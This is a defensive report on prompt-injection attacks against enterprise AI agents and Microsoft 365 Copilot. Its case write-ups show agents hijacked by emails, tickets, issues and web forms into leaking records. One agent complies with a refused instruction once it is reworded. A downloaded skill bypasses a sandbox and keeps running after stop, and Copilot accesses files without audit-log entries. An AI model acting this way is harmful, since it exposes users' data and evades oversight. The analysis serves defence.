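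The consultancy McKinsey built a customer service agent of this kind in Copilot Studio, and Microsoft presented it on YouTube as a model example. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer*, published in July 2025, describes how the security firm Zenity built a simplified replica of the agent and attacked it by email.

The agent's job was to read customers' requests, fill in missing details from company records and forward each request to the right employee. It had a file listing which employee handled each account, a connection to the Salesforce customer database, and the ability to send email. Any message that reached its inbox triggered it.

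The researchers first got the agent to email them the names of its files and tools. They then sent an injection naming one file, and the agent emailed back the whole file. The replica's file had only about ten rows, but Zenity found that the agent could leak about 100 rows at a time. Another injection named the Salesforce tool, and the agent replied with dozens of complete customer records, as many as fitted into one email. Nobody at the victim's end had to click or approve anything.

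Under Microsoft's criteria, the first step alone might not have counted as a vulnerability, although the later steps depended on it.

### The platform's failing and the builder's

The platform failed because its filter let the injected instructions through and the model followed them, which no customer could have fixed. Zenity reported the problem on 21 February 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on 24 April, rated it critical and paid a bounty of $8,000. Zenity concluded from its own tests that the fix was mainly classifiers that recognised the injections. The original emails stopped working, but an attacker could still look for other wordings. Office 365 IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection*, written for administrators, likewise concludes that the fix works for the attack as Zenity described it.

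The builder designed the agent badly. It accepted email from anyone. It could fetch customer records in bulk, although it handled one request at a time, and it could write to any address, although its job was to forward requests to colleagues. If the builder had limited outgoing mail to the company's own addresses, the agent could still have forwarded requests, but the records could not have reached the attacker by email, whatever the attacker wrote.

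Microsoft shares some of the blame for the design, because it had promoted the original, McKinsey's agent, as an example to follow. According to Zenity, that agent also responded to any email. A customer who copied it would have had some reason to think the design was safe.

The $8,000 payment is hard to reconcile with the terms of Microsoft's 2026 Copilot bounty, which excluded flaws in badly designed agents that users had built. Zenity's report involved both a weak filter and a carelessly designed agent, so customers cannot be sure how Microsoft would classify a similar one.

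Other agents have had similar problems. Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) describes a December test in which a travel agent built with Copilot Studio revealed credit card data and booked a trip for $0. Petri's *Researchers Discover Major Data-Leak Risk in Microsoft Copilot Studio AI Agents* attributes the result to overly broad permissions and loosely defined actions, both of which the builder controls. CX Today's *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records* reports Zenity's warning that more than 3,500 public-facing agents were vulnerable to similar injections, though Zenity sells protection for agents.

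### Who can send the agent text

Zenity advises builders to list the exact email addresses that can trigger an agent. This would suit an agent that processes delivery notices from Lindhaven's six regular carriers, although an attacker who broke into a carrier's mailbox could still trigger it. Such a list would not work for a customer service agent, which has to accept mail from people who have never written before.

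GitHub offers a graded version for agents that work on code. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes software that ranks each comment or code change by its author's standing and by whether a maintainer has approved it. The customer sets a minimum rank, and the software withholds anything below it from the agent. A code-review agent can be limited to material that maintainers have already accepted. An agent that sorts problem reports from the public needs a lower minimum, so more of an attacker's text can reach it.

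If reading strangers' messages is the agent's purpose, the customer has to get most of its protection from the other choices.

### Whose access rights the agent uses

ServiceNow sells software for handling IT support tickets. Its AI product, Now Assist, lets agents call on one another for help. Aaron Costello, a researcher at the security firm AppOmni, tested whether a malicious ticket could exploit this. He set up an account that could create tickets but not read other people's, then used it to file a ticket with hidden instructions to copy the text of a confidential ticket into his own.

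An administrator then asked a harmless agent, which only categorised tickets, to process the new one. The agent recruited a second agent that could edit records, and the second agent copied the confidential text to where Costello's restricted account could read it. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, agents gave a malicious user administrator rights or emailed data out.

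By default, Now Assist agents run with the access rights of the person who starts the interaction. Here that was the administrator, so the agents used the administrator's rights to follow the ticket's instructions, much as Copilot can use Noor's rights to follow instructions in a stranger's email.

Giving an agent its own credential can go wrong too. GitHub's Agentic Workflows, released as a public preview in June (GitHub, 2026), are AI agents that run automatically on code projects. In July, Levi's *GitLost* showed that an outsider could use one to read an organisation's private code. In its own account, Levi's firm, Noma Security, had set up a workflow that responded to "issues", the problem reports that anyone can post on a public project. The agent read each issue, answered in a public comment, and could read the organisation's private projects.

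Levi posted an issue that looked like a request from a sales executive, and the agent published a file from a private project. According to Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026), GitHub Copilot had refused the same instruction when the instruction was given by itself. Copilot complied after the researchers added a linking word that made the instruction look like part of the existing task.

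A workflow can read other private projects only if the customer adds a credential for this, according to GitHub's *Cross-Repository Operations*. Sunil's *GitHub Is Falling Apart Before Our Very Eyes* reports that the tested workflow had a credential covering every project in the organisation. GitHub also has a setting that restricts which projects the agent can read, but in September 2026 it still defaulted to every project the credential could open. The customer therefore made the decisive mistake, and GitHub's default did not limit its effect.

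Levi told SC Media that the danger comes from giving an agent access to private material while it takes input from the public. Lindhaven's service agent should therefore have its own account, which can read order details and little else. It should not run under the service manager's account, which can open every customer's file.

### Tools, other agents and added skills

An agent's tools limit what an attacker can do with it. Zenity's replica had a general tool for retrieving Salesforce records. A tool that takes one order number and returns that order's status would support many customer enquiries, but an attacker could not use it to copy the whole database in one request.

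The builder also has to count the tools of any other agent that the first one can call. In ServiceNow's product, agents that a customer publishes to the same assistant join the same team and are visible to one another by default. AppOmni writes that most users, and even administrators, do not know about the software that coordinates these agents. It recommends separate teams, each with only the agents needed for one task, so that an agent that reads tickets cannot call one that edits records.

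Staff can also add abilities to a finished product. A skill for Microsoft's Copilot Cowork is a set of instructions for a task, with up to 20 files, which can include programs. Users can upload skills they find online. In PromptArmor's *Copilot Cowork Sandbox Bypass Gives Attackers Remote Control*, a user asks Cowork to compare two documents with a downloaded skill. The skill produces a proper report, but one of its programs also bypasses the sandbox's network block and takes commands from the attacker's server. The attacker could read the user's email, SharePoint files and chat history, even after the user pressed the stop button.

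PromptArmor reported the bypass on 24 June 2026, and Microsoft had mitigated it by 19 August. Microsoft was responsible for the sandbox, but the user chose the skill. An unknown skill is still a risk after the sandbox is repaired, because Cowork runs it inside an agent that works with the user's permissions. Lindhaven should treat a skill like any other software from the internet and have someone competent inspect it before staff use it. Office 365 IT Pros similarly recommends letting only a limited group build agents and having someone check each one before publication.

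### What a person approves

AppOmni found that the ServiceNow attacks worked only when the agents' tools ran without supervision. It advises customers to require approval for any tool that changes records or sends email. Customers also need to check one system setting that ServiceNow leaves off by default, because turning it on can make supervised tools run without supervision.

The timing of the approval matters because a maintainer who lets an agent start usually cannot tell what it will do once it has read a proposed change. Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026), in *GitInject*, attacked live code-review agents that started automatically whenever an outsider proposed a change. The agents used tools from four AI providers, and each provider's agent fell to at least one severe attack. The researchers point out that a person could block every attack by refusing to let the agent start,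 but approving the start restores the full risk.

GitHub added an approval of this kind in July 2026. TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them* (2026) reports that GitHub now pauses malicious-looking automated runs on public projects until someone with write access reviews them. This helps with obvious attacks, but GitLost's issue looked like an ordinary request from a colleague.

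For Lindhaven's agent, employee review is more useful just before the agent sends a message than when an email arrives. The employee can see the recipient and the data, and judging whether to send them is much easier than judging whether an incoming email contains an injection.

### Where the output can go

Salesforce's agent platform, Agentforce, had a flaw that Noma called ForcedLeak. Companies using Salesforce can put a sales enquiry form on their website, and an attacker could hide instructions in the form's description field, which holds up to 42,000 characters. When an employee later asked Agentforce about the enquiry, the agent followed the instructions. It could collect customer data and put it in the address of an image on an outside server, as ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* explains.

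Salesforce's list of permitted sites should have blocked the image, but one domain on the list had expired, so an attacker could take it over. In EchoLeak, by contrast, the permitted sites that passed the data on were Microsoft's own. Anyone who keeps such a list has to check it regularly.

A list of permitted sites would not have stopped GitLost, because the agent leaked the data in a public comment, where it was supposed to write. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) had warned in March that a hijacked agent could put secrets in public comments. GitHub's safe outputs mechanism limits what agents can publish, but a permitted comment can still contain private text. GitHub Next acknowledges that its integrity filter cannot prevent leaks between projects, because the system tracks private data but does not yet block it. Until it does, customers should make sure that any agent that writes in public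 cannot read private data.

### How the vendors responded

Microsoft and Salesforce treated the reported problems as flaws to repair. ServiceNow told AppOmni that its agents had behaved as intended and clarified its documentation. GitHub's position is less clear. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reported in July that GitHub had not added Noma's proposed warning to its documentation and had not answered questions from The Register, a technology news site.

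| Case | Vendor's response | What the customer still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Zenity's Copilot Studio test | Repaired: Microsoft blocked the reported injections | Limit senders, tools and recipients |
| ForcedLeak | Repaired and enforced a stricter rule: Salesforce recovered the domain and blocked output to untrusted addresses | Check the list of trusted addresses and look for suspicious enquiries already in the database |
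| ServiceNow agents | Called the behaviour intended and updated the documentation | Separate the agents and supervise powerful tools |
| GitLost | No repair or documentation warning by the time of disclosure | Narrow the credential and the list of readable projects |
| Copilot Cowork skill | Repaired: Microsoft mitigated the sandbox bypass | Inspect skills before use |

Salesforce received the report of the ForcedLeak flaw on 28 July 2025 and had its fixes in place by 8 September. Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* reports that users also had to enforce the trusted addresses and audit their existing enquiries. The audit is necessary because instructions planted before the fixes could still be in the database.

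ServiceNow has a point, since customers can change all the settings involved. Costello himself told The Hacker News (2025) that the behaviour "isn't a bug in the AI" but follows from default options. But because ServiceNow chose those defaults, it cannot reasonably leave the whole problem to its customers. An administrator who has never heard of agent discovery did not choose to turn it on. ServiceNow could have left it off by default, which would have protected customers who don't read the documentation.

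GitLost closely resembles Zenity's test. In both, a builder gave an agent private data, public input and a way to answer, and a filter failed to catch the injection. Microsoft paid for Zenity's report and changed its product, while GitHub, which Microsoft owns, announced no comparable repair for GitLost. A customer therefore cannot assume that a vendor will fix an attack on an agent just because another vendor fixed a similar one.

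GitHub has since changed some defaults for automated work on code. From 2 December 2026, it blocks a type of event on public projects that can let an outsider's proposed change start a run with access to the project's secrets. This block would not have prevented GitLost, which started with an issue rather than a proposed change. When Agentic Workflows became generally available in November, its agents had read-only access by default, and separate jobs handled any writing. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) notes that these protections do not cover direct write permissions or custom jobs, so security still depends in large part on each customer's configuration.

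Microsoft (2026) has already observed injection attempts in public code projects that used AI workflows from several vendors. It advises treating a workflow as high-risk if it reads untrusted content and can also access secrets, read files or communicate externally.

### Redesigning the customer service agent

Of the three conditions for data theft, Willison considers the way out generally the easiest to remove. Lindhaven could apply this to a customer service agent like Zenity's by dividing the work so that no unattended process both reads strangers' emails and sends customer data:

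1. A language model reads the incoming email. It has no tools and no access to customer records. It can only choose a request type from a fixed list and copy out an order number.
2. Ordinary software checks that the order number has the right format and belongs to the customer whose address is on the email. It looks up the order with an account that can read only the order's status and the responsible employee.
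3. The software puts these details into a standard notice and sends it to that employee. It takes the address from Lindhaven's staff list, never from the email.
4. The employee opens the original email, reads it and replies.

Zenity's injections would now reach a model that has no records to reveal and cannot send anything. An attacker might still get it to choose the wrong request type, so that an enquiry goes to the wrong colleague. The form should have no field for a free-text summary, because the attacker's words could reach the next step through it. Those words would do little harm while the next step is a fixed template, but they could do more if someone later replaced the template with another language model.

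The notice should also link to the original email instead of forwarding it. A forwarded copy would come from one of Lindhaven's own addresses, so a rule that keeps outside email away from Copilot might let it through.

If Lindhaven wants to answer simple questions about delivery dates automatically, the software can send a standard reply to the address already on file for the order. An attacker who forges a customer's address then receives nothing, and one who has broken into a customer's mailbox learns only about that customer's orders.

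Complaints and unusual requests need a reply based on both the email and the customer's record. A language model can draft the reply if it has access to only one customer's record and cannot send email. Lindhaven should display the draft as plain text, without images or active links, because EchoLeak needed only a displayed image to get data out. The employee checks the recipient and the contents before sending. A tired employee may approve a bad draft, but this would expose one customer's data rather than the whole database.

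This version automates less than the original, so employees have to answer more of the mail themselves. The extra work is probably acceptable for a company that receives a few dozen enquiries a day. It would be a much greater burden for a retailer that receives thousands, which would have a stronger reason to add standard replies than to give the model more freedom.

Lindhaven should test the finished agent in its real set-up, with invented customer records. Isbarov and colleagues compared live tests of code agents with three simulators that imitate an agent's tools. Of 69 attack routes, 14 worked in the live systems. The best simulator missed ten of those 14, and the other two missed all of them.

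## Settings and logs in the customer's hands

A customer that never builds an agent still decides how much of its data the finished copilot can reach. Microsoft writes that an attacker who injects a prompt into Microsoft 365 Copilot is limited to the user's own permissions, which helps contain the damage. This is accurate, and even EchoLeak stayed within that limit. But Lindhaven set the limit itself, through its folder permissions.

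### Why the user's permissions are a weak limit

Oversharing means giving staff access to more files than their work needs. Minasyan (2025), in *Mitigate Oversharing to Govern Microsoft 365 Copilot and Agents*, attributes most of it to configuration rather than malice. A site's privacy setting may admit everyone in the company, or new sharing links may work for everyone by default. A folder's permissions may no longer match those of the site that contains it. Staff also share files with a built-in group called "everyone except external users". The name suggests a limited group, but at Lindhaven it includes all 180 employees.

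Many overshared files used to be fairly safe because hardly anyone knew where they were. In an example from Microsoft's *Restricted SharePoint Search*, a marketing specialist asks Copilot about budgets, and the answer draws on a little-known budgeting site whose owner never set proper permissions. An attacker can likewise have Copilot look for planned acquisitions without knowing that Lindhaven keeps its plan in a folder called "Spring". Microsoft's *Assess and Remediate Data Oversharing for Copilot Readiness* warns that someone who takes over one employee's account can use AI to search every document the account can open.

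Figures on the extent of oversharing come mainly from companies that sell remedies for it. Cyera's *Announcing the Copilot Risk Report* reports that more than 23,000 sensitive files are open to every employee in a typical environment. In a ShareGate survey covered in HRD's *AI governance gap exposes sensitive Microsoft 365 data*, 93 per cent of IT leaders were confident that their Microsoft 365 governance was ready for AI, but 29 per cent said AI tools had already brought up sensitive data that should not have been accessible.

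### Cleaning up permissions and hiding sites

*Secure and Govern Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Ke and Minasyan, 2026) recommends finding the riskiest sites, then applying temporary limits to Copilot, and then repairing the permissions. This order makes sense because an administrator can set a temporary limit in a few minutes, while a thorough clean-up can take months.

Microsoft's tools can help with the search, but their defaults may miss the worst folder. Minasyan explains that an automatic weekly assessment looks for sensitive and widely shared files on the company's 100 most active sites. "Spring" may well be on a site that three directors use once a month, in which case an administrator would have to run a custom assessment to find it.

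Restricted Access Control limits a site to a chosen group of people, even if individual files on it have been shared more widely. It controls who can open the files, so it applies both in Copilot and outside it.

Restricted Content Discovery is weaker and meant as a stopgap. It keeps a site's files out of Copilot's search results but does not change permissions, so an employee who knows where a file is can still open it. Files that the user had recently viewed, edited or shared could still appear in Copilot until Microsoft closed that gap in July 2026, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Restricted Content Discovery Gets a Makeover* (2026). The setting does not cover OneDrive. It also does not stop Copilot from summarising a document the user has open, according to Microsoft's *Restrict discovery of SharePoint sites and content*. On a site with more than 500,000 items, the setting can take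 over a week to work fully.

An older setting, Restricted SharePoint Search, does the reverse and lets Copilot search only an approved list of up to 100 sites, along with files the user has already worked with. Microsoft has blocked new use since 31 July 2026 and will switch the setting off on 31 January 2027. *Retirement of Restricted SharePoint Search* (2026) warns that Microsoft will not move customers' lists to the newer tool, and that restricted content may become discoverable again. A company that turned the setting on and forgot about it could therefore lose the protection without changing anything.

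### One hijacked session before and after a clean-up

Suppose an attacker gains control of one of Noor's Copilot sessions. The table gives invented figures for how many files she can open before and after Lindhaven narrows its permissions. "Sensitive" files are those that would harm the company or its staff if leaked.

| Files Noor can open | Before: all | Before: sensitive | After: all | After: sensitive |
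|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing site | 6,000 | 900 | 6,000 | 900 |
| Her own files and files shared with her | 1,500 | 100 | 1,500 | 100 |
| Engineering drawings | 14,000 | 1,100 | 600 | 60 |
| Personnel files | 2,500 | 1,800 | 0 | 0 |
| Directors' folders, including "Spring" | 300 | 250 | 0 | 0 |
| Handbook, forms and notices | 3,000 | 0 | 3,000 | 0 |
| Total | 27,300 | 4,150 | 11,100 | 1,060 |

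The clean-up removes her access to about three quarters of the sensitive files, and she keeps everything she needs for her work. The table shows how many files an attacker could choose from. The attacker would not have copied all 4,150, because EchoLeak could take only what was in the model's context and a web address holds a limited amount of text.

The benefit is larger for the company as a whole. Before the clean-up, an attacker could reach the personnel files through any of 180 employees. Afterwards, only the four people in the personnel department can open them. If the attacker writes to all 180 employees and each attempt has an independent 1 per cent chance of success, the chance of hijacking at least one session that can reach those files falls from about 84 per cent (1 − 0.99^180) to about 4 per cent (1 − 0.99^4). Real attempts are not independent, so the exact figures mean little,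 but the reduction would be large under most assumptions.

Noor's contracts and price lists are as exposed as before, and so is her mailbox, which the table omits. Microsoft's *Security considerations when adopting AI tools* advises customers to trust AI only with information they "could afford to expose". By that standard, Lindhaven would have to keep Copilot away from the 900 sensitive purchasing files, which are the main reason Noor has it.

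### Labels and data loss prevention rules

To keep Copilot from using a file or email with a sensitivity label such as "confidential", an administrator has to either write a data loss prevention (DLP) rule that names the label or use a label that restricts the right to extract text from a file. Copilot follows that restriction.

The rule takes effect when Copilot gathers material for an answer, so a hijacked model never receives the blocked text. Microsoft lists several gaps. The rule does not cover calendar invitations or emails sent before 1 January 2025, and it covers files only if they are stored in SharePoint or OneDrive. A blocked file can still appear among the answer's sources, where its name may reveal sensitive information. According to Cyera, about 40 per cent of the file types that companies use, including images and ZIP archives, cannot carry a label.

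The main difficulty is choosing what to label. Lindhaven can block "Spring" and the personnel files with little inconvenience, since few people need Copilot to summarise them. If it also blocked supplier contracts, Copilot could no longer answer Noor's question about delivery dates.

A newer DLP rule keeps Copilot from processing outside email and would probably have stopped EchoLeak and the three ReLeak chains. It has been in public preview since June 2026, but in November Microsoft postponed general release from January to June 2027 (*DLP to restrict processing external emails in M365 Copilot and Copilot Chat*, 2026). In a test for Office 365 for IT Pros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026), a message from Google stayed in the inbox but Copilot could no longer find it. The rule also applies to email that arrived before the customer turned it on, including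 any attacker's message already in a mailbox.

The rule treats an email as external if the sender's domain is not one of the customer's own. Email from a sister company with its own tenant is therefore external, but email from an attacker who has taken over a colleague's mailbox would presumably be treated as internal.

Office 365 for IT Pros suggests using an "administrative unit", a defined group of accounts, to apply the rule only to executives and others whom attackers are likely to target. That would let Noor keep her suppliers' emails in Copilot while protecting the managing director. But Microsoft's documentation states that DLP rules for Copilot do not support administrative units, and the test did not include one, so Lindhaven would have to check that this works before relying on it. Alternatively, it could withhold Copilot from the few people who can open everything.

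### Filtering email, web search and connectors

Microsoft also sells a filter that works before an email reaches the mailbox. Microsoft's *Prompt injection protection for email* (2026) explains that Defender for Office 365, its email security product, now treats an email with a detected injection as high-confidence phishing and quarantines it. Microsoft (2026) later moved general release from September to early October. Like Microsoft's other filters, this one can miss an injection that reads like business mail. The DLP rule avoids this weakness because it checks only where the email came from.

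Lindhaven may also overlook its shared mailboxes, such as one for orders. Copilot can read any shared mailbox the user has access to, and anyone outside the company can send email to that mailbox. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026) therefore advises customers to license the filter for every shared mailbox that receives outside email.

Turning off web search stops Copilot from picking up instructions on web pages it finds by searching. It would not have blocked SearchLeak's route through Bing or the ReLeak image chain, because neither used Copilot's web search. A separate DLP rule, still in preview, blocks web searches only when the user's prompt contains sensitive details such as card numbers. This keeps those details out of search queries but offers little protection against injections.

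Removing a connector takes away both a source of outside text and a store of data that an attacker could reach. If Lindhaven needs the connector, it can at least restrict what the connector may read.

| Control | Step of an attack it affects | Cost in usefulness | Default and licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower permissions, including Restricted Access Control | What a hijacked session can reach | Staff have to request files they turn out to need | The customer's own work; tools included with Copilot |
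| Restricted Content Discovery | What Copilot's search finds | Less complete answers | Off; included with Copilot |
| DLP rule for labelled items | Whether the model receives the contents | No summaries of those items | Off until an administrator writes it; needs labels from Microsoft Purview |
| DLP rule for outside email | Whether the attacker's email reaches the model | Answers omit suppliers' and customers' emails | Off; in preview |
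| Defender's injection filter | Whether the attacker's email reaches the mailbox | Some genuine mail may end up in quarantine | On, but only with Defender for Office 365 Plan 2 or Microsoft 365 E5 |
| No web search | Whether web pages can supply instructions | No current outside information | An administrator has to block it |
| Fewer or narrower connectors | What comes in and what an attacker can reach | Answers omit the connected system's data | The customer decides which to add |
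| No Copilot for high-risk users | The whole attack, for those users | They lose the product | The customer assigns the licences |

The only control in this table that is on by default requires one of Microsoft's more expensive licences. A customer that buys Copilot and changes nothing gets Microsoft's built-in filters and keeps its existing permissions.

### What the records contain

If auditing is on, Microsoft logs every interaction with Copilot. According to Microsoft, each record shows who used Copilot, when and in which program. It also lists the files, emails and other items that Copilot accessed, with their sensitivity labels and any policy that blocked access. The record has a field for the model that produced the answer, which is useful when Copilot picks the model automatically.

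Two fields concern prompt injection. "JailbreakDetected" applies to the user's prompt, and "XPIADetected" applies to each item that Copilot accessed. An investigator can therefore use a positive XPIADetected entry to identify the document that contained the suspected injection.

Nakibly (2025), in *How Microsoft Defender helps security teams detect prompt injection attacks*, describes how Defender turns these detections into alerts. Security staff can also search for them if the company has connected Defender for Cloud Apps to Office. At the time, Defender reported direct injections and indirect ones from SharePoint files. Nakibly does not mention indirect injections from email, the route EchoLeak and ReLeak used. The ready-made alerts also concentrate on risky users, internet addresses and sessions. That helps against an employee who keeps trying to break Copilot's rules, but in a zero-click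 attack the user is someone like Noor, working as usual from her own desk.

The fields also record only what Microsoft's classifiers detected. EchoLeak evaded those classifiers, so Lindhaven could not have taken a log with no detections as proof that it was safe. Detections are most useful as a warning that someone is attempting an attack, since an attacker's failed attempts may come before a successful one.

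Microsoft's audit logs "do not store full prompt and response text", according to the company's investigation playbook, as quoted by the news site TechInformed. Microsoft keeps the text in a hidden folder in the user's mailbox, where a compliance administrator can search it. In *Investigating M365 Copilot Activity with Sentinel & Defender XDR*, Lepakshi (2025) likewise tells investigators to go from Defender to Purview, Microsoft's compliance service, to read prompts and answers.

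### How long the records last

Copilot's audit records expire after 180 days, even under the premium audit licence, unless the customer writes its own retention policy, according to the guide *Copilot Interaction Audit Logging*. Microsoft's one-year default under that licence applies only to records from Exchange, SharePoint, OneDrive and its identity service, Entra. Customers could easily miss this, because Microsoft's security overview for Copilot gives the retention period as up to 180 days under the standard licence and up to one year under the premium one.

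The default 180 days of records is short for a customer who waits for a public announcement. When Cato disclosed ReLeak on 3 December 2026, the default records went back to about 6 June. If the flaws had existed since the spring, any evidence from then was already gone, and the customer would lose another day of records for each day it waited.

The customer sets a separate retention schedule for the text of conversations. Microsoft's *Apply retention policies to Copilot prompts and responses* explains that expired text stays searchable for at least a day before permanent deletion, or longer if it is under legal hold. A company that deletes chats after 30 days could still see in December that Copilot read a stranger's email in September, but not what Copilot then wrote.

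### What Lindhaven could reconstruct

Suppose Lindhaven reads about ReLeak and wants to know whether anyone used it against Noor. An administrator could search the audit log for interactions in which Copilot read both an outside email and a confidential file. Many would match, because Copilot also reads both when Noor asks ordinary questions about deliveries. The administrator could narrow the results to those where the email was unrelated to the question, such as a stranger's message that Copilot read when Noor asked about her holidays. If the text of Copilot's answer still exists, it might contain a strange image address.

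Neither the log nor the text would prove that the data left. Echelon Risk + Cyber, a security firm writing about SearchLeak, warns that Microsoft 365 audit logs alone leave gaps and recommends also collecting records from employees' computers. Those records might show the browser's request for the image, but they would not show any of the ReLeak file chain.

Lindhaven could still estimate roughly what leaked. It should assume the attacker has the files that Copilot read in the suspicious interaction and the earlier part of the chat. It could then warn the suppliers concerned and judge whether it has to report a personal data breach, which the law may require within only a few days.

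Even this takes staff and licences that a small company may lack. Microsoft's playbook relies on Purview, two Defender products and Sentinel, its system for collecting and searching security logs. A pump maker would probably have to hire an outside firm, and it should save its logs before looking for one.

### Confidential emails that Copilot summarised anyway

All these settings and records depend on Microsoft's software working as described, and twice in recent years it did not. In January 2026, the DLP rule for labelled items stopped protecting some emails, and on 21 January customers reported that Copilot Chat was summarising messages labelled confidential. In advisory CW1226324, Microsoft blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026).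 Noor's Sent Items folder would contain every offer and counter-offer she had made to a supplier. By 10 February, a fix was reaching customers.

Petri's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails Despite DLP Safeguards* quotes Microsoft as acknowledging that Copilot summarised confidential emails even though customers had applied a label and configured a rule. A Microsoft spokesperson told Windows Report, in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Summarized Confidential Emails Despite DLP Policies*, that the fault gave nobody access to information "they weren't already authorized to see". The spokesperson also said that access controls and data protection policies had "remained intact", although Copilot had not behaved as Microsoft intended.

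The point about access is correct, since the emails were the user's own. But companies write such a rule to keep confidential text away from a model that a stranger might be directing, and for at least 20 days the rule failed to do so in two folders. The policies remained intact only in the sense that customers' settings had not changed. None of these reports mentions an attacker who used the fault.

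Customers had little chance of noticing the fault. Office 365 for IT Pros, a site whose writers specialise in such settings, learned of it from a reader's comment, although Microsoft's advisory listed the site's own tenant as affected. By the time the site ran a test, the fix had already arrived. It called on Microsoft to publish a report on the cause and asked whether the fault had always existed.

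### Missing entries in the audit log

The other failure affected the audit log. In July 2025, Zack Korman of the security training company Pistachio found that Copilot sometimes summarised a file without the log showing the access. He could make this happen at will by asking Copilot not to link to the file. He had noticed the gap by chance while testing one of his company's products, so he concluded that other customers' logs were probably incomplete as well.

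Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You* reports that Microsoft told Korman a full fix would be out on 17 August. Microsoft also said it would not assign the flaw a public catalogue number, because customers had nothing to install. When he objected that this was not Microsoft's published policy, he learned that Microsoft had rated the flaw "important" and that only "critical" flaws get a number. He accepts that this second reason fits the policy, though he disagrees with it. On 14 August, Microsoft told him it had no plans to inform customers. Michael Bargury of Zenity had disclosed the same problem a year earlier.

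This is Korman's account of private exchanges, and his company sells security products. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) confirms the gap in the logs and the fix. The fix could not restore missing entries, so a customer investigating an incident from before 18 August 2025 cannot treat the log as complete.

Korman was mainly worried about dishonest employees, but the flaw may also have helped outsiders. Both flaws existed at the same time until Microsoft fixed EchoLeak in mid-2025. The instruction that kept EchoLeak's email out of the answer's references might therefore also have kept it out of the log, though nobody has reported testing this.

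After the January fault, VentureBeat advised companies to put labelled test messages in chosen folders every month and check that Copilot cannot retrieve them. Lindhaven should include Sent Items and Drafts. It can also test the log by asking Copilot to summarise a harmless file without linking to it, then checking that the audit record names the file.

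## What contracts, certificates and insurance cover

If an injected email makes Copilot leak Lindhaven's price list, any claim against Microsoft depends first on the contract between them, because the published responsibility models are not binding. The contract's standard terms commit Microsoft to sound security practice in general. Neither Microsoft's Product Terms nor Anthropic's commercial terms mention prompt injection or set a level of resistance to it.

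### What the vendors promise

Microsoft's Customer Agreement covers warranties and liability, its Product Terms add rules for AI services, and its Data Protection Addendum covers security and incidents. Customers keep the edition of the addendum that was in force when they bought or last renewed. The table uses the April 2025 edition, Microsoft (2025), but a company buying now should read the November 2026 edition, available from Microsoft (2026). The liability terms come from a copy of the Customer Agreement on the UK government's contracts website, and that copy may include changes for public bodies.

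When a company buys Claude directly for its staff, Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* apply. The *Data Processing Addendum* (2025) covers security, and the *Service Specific Terms* cover unfinished products.

| | Microsoft | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Security | "Appropriate" measures that meet ISO 27001, 27002 and 27018; yearly outside audits | "Reasonable and appropriate" measures; yearly outside audits and penetration tests |
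| Incident notice | Without undue delay once Microsoft knows of a breach affecting the customer's data | Within 48 hours once Anthropic knows of a breach affecting personal data |
| Warranty | The service will meet its service level agreement | None for the service or its output, which come "as is" |
| Customer's duties | Judge whether the security is sufficient; follow the AI code of conduct; answer for agents it builds | Check output before relying on it; answer for all activity under its account |
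| Liability cap | 12 months' subscription fees for the product | 12 months' fees |
| Excluded losses | Indirect losses, lost profits, loss of business information | Indirect losses, lost profits, lost data |
| Outsiders' claims the vendor defends | Intellectual property | Intellectual property |
| Previews and betas | "As is" | No indemnity; liability of at most $1,000 |

OpenAI's terms are similar where they overlap with these. *OpenAI Business Terms*, an automated summary by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, gives the same 12-month cap. It also quotes OpenAI's promise to report incidents affecting personal data "without undue delay" and an indemnity for business customers that covers intellectual property claims over output. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* does say that the company continuously monitors for prompt injection, but this describes OpenAI's practice, and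 a customer could not easily turn it into a claim for damages.

"Appropriate" is a flexible standard, and Lindhaven could argue that a filter that let through an attack like EchoLeak did not meet it. But the customer also agrees in the Microsoft addendum that Microsoft's practices provide security appropriate to the risk for its personal data. Anthropic's customers accept a similar clause. After a leak, Lindhaven would have to dispute something it had agreed to, or show that Microsoft had not followed its own practices. Microsoft could also argue that no vendor knows how to block every injection.

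The warranty is even less useful, because a service level agreement mostly covers how much of the time a service is available. If Copilot had run without interruption during the months when the EchoLeak vulnerability was unpatched, Microsoft would still have met the agreement.

The DLP rule that keeps outside email away from Copilot is a preview, and Microsoft provides previews "with all faults", so Lindhaven would have no warranty claim if the rule failed.

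### Duties and risks that the customer accepts

Microsoft's Product Terms make the customer responsible for the design and use of any agent it creates, even one that started from a Microsoft template. A service manager who copied Microsoft's showcase customer service agent would therefore have little basis in the contract for blaming the example. Templates and connectors from other companies come under those companies' terms, and Microsoft accepts no liability for them. According to ConductAtlas, OpenAI has also required its customers since September 2026 to set limits for their autonomous agents, monitor them and take responsibility for the transactions the agents make.

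Under Microsoft's Customer Agreement, Lindhaven must defend Microsoft against a third party's claim that Lindhaven's use of a product broke the law or harmed someone, and the liability cap does not apply to this duty. If a leak exposed a supplier's confidential drawings and the supplier sued Microsoft, Microsoft might ask Lindhaven to take over the defence. Lindhaven could reply that the attacker and a faulty filter caused the harm, not its own use of Copilot, but the clause does not settle which view is right.

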